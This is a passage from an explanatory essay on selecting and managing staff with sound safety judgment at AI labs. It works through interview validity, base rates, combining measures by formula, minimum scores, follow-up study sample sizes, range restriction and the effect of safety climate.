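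Suppose that 30% of 1,000 applicants have sound safety judgment, and a lab hires the 200 with the highest scores. These numbers are only illustrative, since nobody knows the base rate at any lab. If scores and judgment both follow a bell curve, the people hired are those who score at least 0.84 standard deviations above the average applicant, and the people with sound judgment are those at least 0.52 above the average for judgment. The share of hires with sound judgment is then:

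P(score above 0.84 and judgment above 0.52) ÷ P(score above 0.84)

The second probability is 0.20. At a validity of 0.42 the first is 0.105, so about 53% of hires have sound judgment.

Under the same assumptions, the chance that a candidate with a score of x has sound judgment is Φ((rx − 0.52) / √(1 − r²)), where r is the validity and Φ(z) is the share of a bell curve below z. At a validity of 0.42, the chance is 43% for the last person hired and 64% for someone scoring two standard deviations above average.

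The table gives the share of hires with sound judgment for several base rates. The validity of 0.42 is the average for structured interviews in predicting job performance. The other two validities are correlations with citizenship behavior, which were 0.51 when Buehl's students answered honestly and 0.13 when they tried to impress.

| Validity | 10% of applicants have it | 30% have it | 50% have it |
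|---|---|---|---|
| 0.51 | 26% | 58% | 79% |
| 0.42 | 23% | 53% | 74% |
| 0.13 | 13% | 37% | 57% |
| 0 | 10% | 30% | 50% |

With a base rate of 30%, raising the validity from 0.13 to 0.51 increases the share from 37% to 58%. Keeping the validity at 0.13 and raising the base rate to 50% gives almost the same share, 57%. A lab may therefore gain about as much by attracting better applicants as by improving its interview.

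Hiring a smaller share of applicants also helps, but much less when the score predicts poorly. In Taylor and Russell's tables, if 30% of applicants would be good hires, hiring the top 5% instead of the top 20% raises the share of good hires from 51% to 63% at a validity of 0.40, but only from 38% to 42% at a validity of 0.15.

These are averages, and results for small groups of hires vary a lot by luck. personnelSelectionUtility's *Taylor-Russell and the Thomas-Owen-Gunst multivariate extension*, a guide to a statistics package, treats each hire as a toss of a weighted coin. By that method, a lab that hires ten people using an interview with a validity of 0.42 has a 13% chance of getting three or fewer with sound judgment. A lab whose interview predicts nothing has a 15% chance of getting five or more, so neither lab could tell from one group of ten whether its interview works.

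### Weighing the two mistakes

In the example with a validity of 0.42, the lab hires 95 people without sound judgment and rejects 195 who have it. Whether that is acceptable depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does.

Suppose that a bad hire does k times as much harm as rejecting a good candidate. If a candidate has sound judgment with probability p, the expected harm of hiring them is (1 − p) × k and the expected harm of rejecting them is p. The lab should hire them only if p is greater than k / (k + 1).

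If hiring a bad applicant is as harmful as rejecting a good one, the lab should hire only applicants who have more than a 50% chance of being good. At a validity of 0.42, the top 11% of applicants meet that threshold. If a bad hire is three times as harmful, the threshold rises to 75%, and only about three applicants in 1,000 reach it. At a validity of 0.13, only about one in 36,000 would reach even 50%.

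A lab with 200 jobs to fill can't hire only the few candidates it is sure of. So if a job would let one careless person do serious damage, the lab needs either better evidence about the candidates or a change to the job that limits the harm a bad hire can do. For example, an engineer who needs two colleagues to approve each test plan can do less harm than one who can start a test alone.

Labs may also misjudge how often they make each mistake. A bad hire may cause an incident that everyone hears about, while a good candidate the lab rejected goes to work somewhere else. A lab that learns only from its visible mistakes will tend to become too strict.

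### Combining the interview, exercise and record

A second measure helps most when it predicts well and isn't strongly correlated with the first. If a lab puts two scores on the same scale and averages them, the validity of the average is (r₁ + r₂) / √(2 + 2c), where r₁ and r₂ are the two validities and c is the correlation between the scores.

If a structured interview has a validity of 0.42 and a work sample has a validity of 0.33, the average of the two scores has a validity of 0.47 when they correlate at 0.3. That would rise to 0.53 if the scores were uncorrelated and fall to 0.40 if they correlated at 0.8. At 0.8, the average would be slightly worse than the interview alone, because the work sample would add little new information and the lab would be giving it too much weight.

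Sackett and colleagues calculated the validity of every combination of one to five common measures: mental ability tests, conscientiousness questionnaires, biographical questionnaires, structured interviews and integrity tests. The average validity was 0.47. In the example with a 30% base rate, that would raise the share of good hires from 53% to 56%. Adding situational judgment tests to all five gave 0.61, which would raise the share to 65%. They didn't include work samples or references, and they measured validity against overall job performance, so a lab can't assume the same gain for safety.

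A better reason for a lab to combine measures is that the exercise tests whether candidates notice a hazard, while the record shows whether they act on one. Coaching also seems to distort the exercise less than it distorts the interview.

Most employers discuss the scores and form an overall impression. In *Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions*, Kuncel, Klieger and colleagues compared this with applying a fixed formula to the scores. Across nine samples, the formulas' predictions had an average correlation of 0.44 with job performance, compared with 0.28 for experts' overall judgments, even though the experts knew the jobs and organisations and often had more information than the formula used. In the lab example, 54% of hires would have sound judgment at a correlation of 0.44, and 45% at 0.28.

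The formula's advantage over the experts was sometimes smaller. In one of the nine samples, the formula scored 0.39 and the experts 0.37. For promotions, the formula averaged 0.42 and the experts 0.36. None of the samples was about safety.

Kuncel and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to inconsistency. A committee might treat a strong exercise as decisive for one candidate and barely mention it for the next. The committee may have a good reason, but earlier research found that shifting the weight given to evidence in this way seldom improves accuracy. A formula based on an expert's own past judgments tends to predict better than the expert does.

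The formula can be as simple as adding up a test score, a grade and an interview rating with equal weights (Neumann, 2021). A lab should first convert each score to standard deviations from the applicant average, because otherwise an exercise marked out of 20 would count for more than an interview marked out of 5.

Suppose that Ana and Ben, the two candidates in the exercise about the customer database, have these scores:

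| | Interview | Exercise | Record | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1.2 | −1.3 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Ben | −0.3 | 1.1 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

Ben scores higher than Ana under the formula. A committee that enjoyed talking to Ana might decide she was nervous during the exercise. If it has evidence of that, it should let her take another version of the exercise and use the new score in the same formula.

A lab with few hires can't estimate the best weights from its own data, but Kuncel and colleagues note that it can take them from published research or from several experts. The lab should also decide in advance how to handle missing scores. For a recent graduate with no record to check, it could average the other two scores.

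### When to set a minimum score

Averaging a candidate's scores lets a strong score make up for a weak one, which is a mistake when the job requires both qualities. An engineer who would defy any manager is no use as the last check on a test plan if she can't spot what is wrong with it.

Setting a minimum score on every measure can exclude more applicants than expected. personnelSelectionUtility gives an example with two measures that half of applicants pass each, with validities of 0.40 and 0.35 and a correlation of 0.30 between them. Only 30% of applicants pass both. If half of all applicants have the quality sought, 71% of those who pass both have it. Hiring the same number of people by their average score would give about 72%, so the minimums make the decision no more accurate and have to be justified by what the job requires.

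The minimum should also be low, because a single result is partly luck. Suppose again that a careful engineer finds 80% of the flaws planted in such exercises and a careless one finds 40%. If the lab plants one flaw and requires candidates to find it, it rejects 20% of careful engineers and 60% of careless ones. If it plants three unrelated flaws and requires candidates to find at least one, it rejects fewer than 1% of careful engineers and still rejects 22% of careless ones.

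### Following up the people hired

A lab could check its measures against later conduct like this:

1. Score applicants on each measure separately, then give the scores to someone outside the hiring team and the management chain, who keeps them sealed. If a measure is new, hire the first group without using it.
2. Decide what will count as good conduct before anyone starts work, and tell new staff about the study.
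3. For two years, record the hazards each person reports, the errors of their own that they disclose, and what they do when someone objects. Have an engineer who doesn't know the scores judge whether each report was justified.
4. Twice a year, ask the manager, some peers and someone who relies on the person's work to describe and rate specific incidents, without consulting each other.
5. Keep people who leave in the study, and ask them why they left. Those who resign over a risk may be the ones the lab most needs to learn about.
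6. Open the scores and compare them with the conduct.

The interview scores have to stay sealed because they could influence how people interpret a new hire's conduct. A manager who knows that a new engineer scored highest in the interview may see her objections as insightful but the same objections from someone else as obstructive.

When the lab counts hazard reports, it should compare people in similar jobs, because an engineer who tests new models has more hazards to report than one who maintains the payroll system. A low count may also mean that people are keeping quiet. *Safety Climate and Injuries* (Beus, 2016) cites a US government audit suggesting that employees fail to report up to two-thirds of workplace injuries and illnesses, partly because they fear discipline or losing rewards. If injured workers don't report their injuries, an engineer who has only seen an odd line in a log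 may well not report it either.

### The weakness of performance ratings

The performance ratings a lab already has are a poor substitute for records of conduct, because they depend heavily on who gives them. *Selection tests work better than we think they do* (Foster, Steel and colleagues, 2024) reports that only 20% to 30% of the variation in ratings comes from the person being rated. Much of the rest comes from differences between raters, such as how lenient they are and what they value in an employee.

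Estimates of agreement between supervisors are higher. *An Updated Meta-Analysis of the Interrater Reliability of Supervisory Performance Ratings* (2024) puts the correlation between two supervisors' ratings at 0.65, compared with an older estimate of about 0.52 cited in *Uncertainty about Rater Variance and Small Dimension Effects Impact Reliability*. The lower percentage is partly due to differences between kinds of rater. In one analysis that Foster and colleagues cite, 16% to 28% of the variation arose because managers, peers and subordinates saw the same person differently. For example, two managers may agree that an engineer is difficult while her peers think she is careful.

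Unreliable supervisor ratings make an interview look less predictive than it is. If an interview has a validity of 0.42 against a perfectly reliable measure, its correlation with one supervisor's ratings would be about 0.34, assuming that two supervisors' ratings correlate at 0.65. Its correlation with the average of three supervisors' ratings would be about 0.39.

Foster and colleagues conclude that selection tests predict performance better than they appear to. A correlation of 0.20 explains only 4% of the variation in ratings, but it explains 13% to 20% of the variation that comes from the person rated. This is a fair defense of selection tests in general, though less reassuring for a lab, because the variation that comes from the person may have little to do with safety.

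### How many people the study needs

Small studies often miss real relationships. Researchers usually want at least an 80% chance of detecting a correlation if it exists, while accepting a 5% risk of a false alarm. The number of people needed for a correlation of r is approximately:

n = 3 + (2.80 / z)², where z = ½ ln((1 + r) / (1 − r))

For a correlation of 0.20, z is 0.2027 and n is about 194.

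| Correlation among the people studied | Hires needed |
|---|---|
| 0.42 | 42 |
| 0.20 | 194 |
| 0.13 | 462 |
| 0.06 | About 2,200 |

A lab that hires ten people a year would need about 19 years to hire 194. If it stopped at 50, it would have only about a 28% chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.20, and might abandon an interview that worked. Foster and colleagues suggest that when the sample is small and only one manager's ratings are available, it may be better not to run such a study.

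Large labs such as Anthropic hire enough people in a year to test whether interview scores predict later conduct. Smaller labs could ask the same questions, score them the same way and pool their results. They could also start by checking whether two interviewers score the same answers similarly, which takes far fewer people and doesn't require waiting to see how hires behave.

### The applicants the lab rejected

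The study also has to allow for range restriction, because the lab can't observe how the people it rejected would have behaved on the job. Among hires from the top 20%, a validity of 0.42 falls to about 0.21, which takes around 175 hires to detect instead of 42. A validity of 0.13 falls to about 0.06, which takes around 2,200 hires, the largest number in the table.

A lab can avoid most of this problem by leaving a new measure out of its first round of hiring decisions, because it will then hire people with both high and low scores.

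A lab that has already used the scores can correct for the missing applicants if it kept everyone's results. Imagine that it hired 200 people purely on their interview scores, and that those scores correlate at 0.17 with colleagues' average ratings of conduct. The reliability of the ratings is 0.85, and the standard deviation of the scores is 0.60 among applicants and 0.40 among hires. Sackett and colleagues advise correcting for unreliable ratings first:

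- 0.17 / √0.85 = 0.18
- The ratio of the standard deviations is 0.60 / 0.40 = 1.5.
- 1.5 × 0.18 / √(1 + (1.5² − 1) × 0.18²) = about 0.27

The corrections don't make the evidence any stronger. With 200 people, the 95% confidence interval around 0.17 runs from 0.03 to 0.30. After the corrections, it runs from about 0.05 to 0.46, so the interview could be anywhere from nearly useless to better than average. The formula is also wrong for a lab that chose people on several measures, as most do. Sackett and colleagues recommend other formulas for that case. Without reliable figures for the applicants, they would leave this correction out and call the result a probable underestimate.

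Testing the interview on existing staff is quicker, because the lab already knows how they behave, but it wouldn't show how well the interview works with candidates who have paid a coach.

### What management does after hiring

People also behave differently depending on where they work. *Safety climate* is employees' shared view of how seriously their organisation takes safety, based on its policies and everyday practice. Several meta-analyses have found it to be a robust predictor of safety outcomes, according to *How is safety climate formed* (He, 2019).

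The 2009 analysis of 90 workplace studies lets readers compare climate and management with a personality trait. The correlations below are corrected for unreliable measurement.

| | Safe behavior | Accidents and injuries |
|---|---|---|
| Safety climate, as individuals see it | 0.49 | −0.14 |
| Safety climate, as groups see it | 0.51 | −0.39 |
| Management's commitment to safety, as individuals see it | 0.40 | −0.21 |
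| Quality of leadership in general | 0.31 | −0.16 |
| Conscientiousness | 0.18 | −0.26 |

Climate is much more strongly related to safe behavior than conscientiousness is. For accidents, the result depends on whether researchers compare individuals or groups, and among individuals conscientiousness has the stronger relationship. Beus and colleagues found that agreeableness, conscientiousness and neuroticism made a substantial contribution of their own even when climate was taken into account, so hiring still matters in a well-run lab.

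The figures for individuals probably exaggerate the effect of climate, since most people reported both the climate and their own conduct. The figures for groups are more credible because most of the information about conduct came from outside observers or records. But they don't prove that climate causes safe behavior, since careful employers may hire careful people, who then describe their workplace as safe.

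If climate does matter, it affects whom a lab should look for. Sackett and colleagues mention an argument that employers with strong training, leadership and culture can select for maximum performance, because these bring everyday performance close to people's best. On this argument, other employers should select for typical performance. A lab where managers welcome delays could therefore rely more on exercises that test whether people can spot hazards. A lab where managers resent delays needs people who will speak up anyway, and they are much harder to identify.

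The people who decide whether the tests are finished shouldn't get a bonus for meeting a release date. A lab also shouldn't reward teams for having few incidents, since they can earn that reward by not reporting any. It could instead count well-founded reports toward promotion, including those that delayed a launch.

**Staged responsibility.** New engineers could be allowed to stop any test from their first day but need a colleague's approval to start a dangerous one. If 47% of hires lack sound judgment, as in the example with a validity of 0.42, both people would lack it in about 22% of randomly chosen pairs. Raising the interview's validity to 0.51 would only reduce the share of hires without it to 42%. The approval helps only if the colleague reads the plan and the more careful of the two gets their way. After a year or so, the lab can extend each person's authority based on how they have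 handled real faults.

**Channels for raising concerns.** An engineer whose manager calls a dangerous result a fluke needs someone else to tell. That person should be outside the manager's chain of command, be able to pause the work, and be required to reply by a fixed date. The lab should check whether people who used the channel got worse reviews or fewer promotions than similar colleagues. If they did, new staff will soon learn to keep quiet, however well they answered interview questions about speaking up.

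Choosing managers deserves the most care, because they do much to create the climate everyone else works in. When a lab promotes from within, it can also draw on years of everyday conduct, including what candidates did when a colleague brought them bad news.
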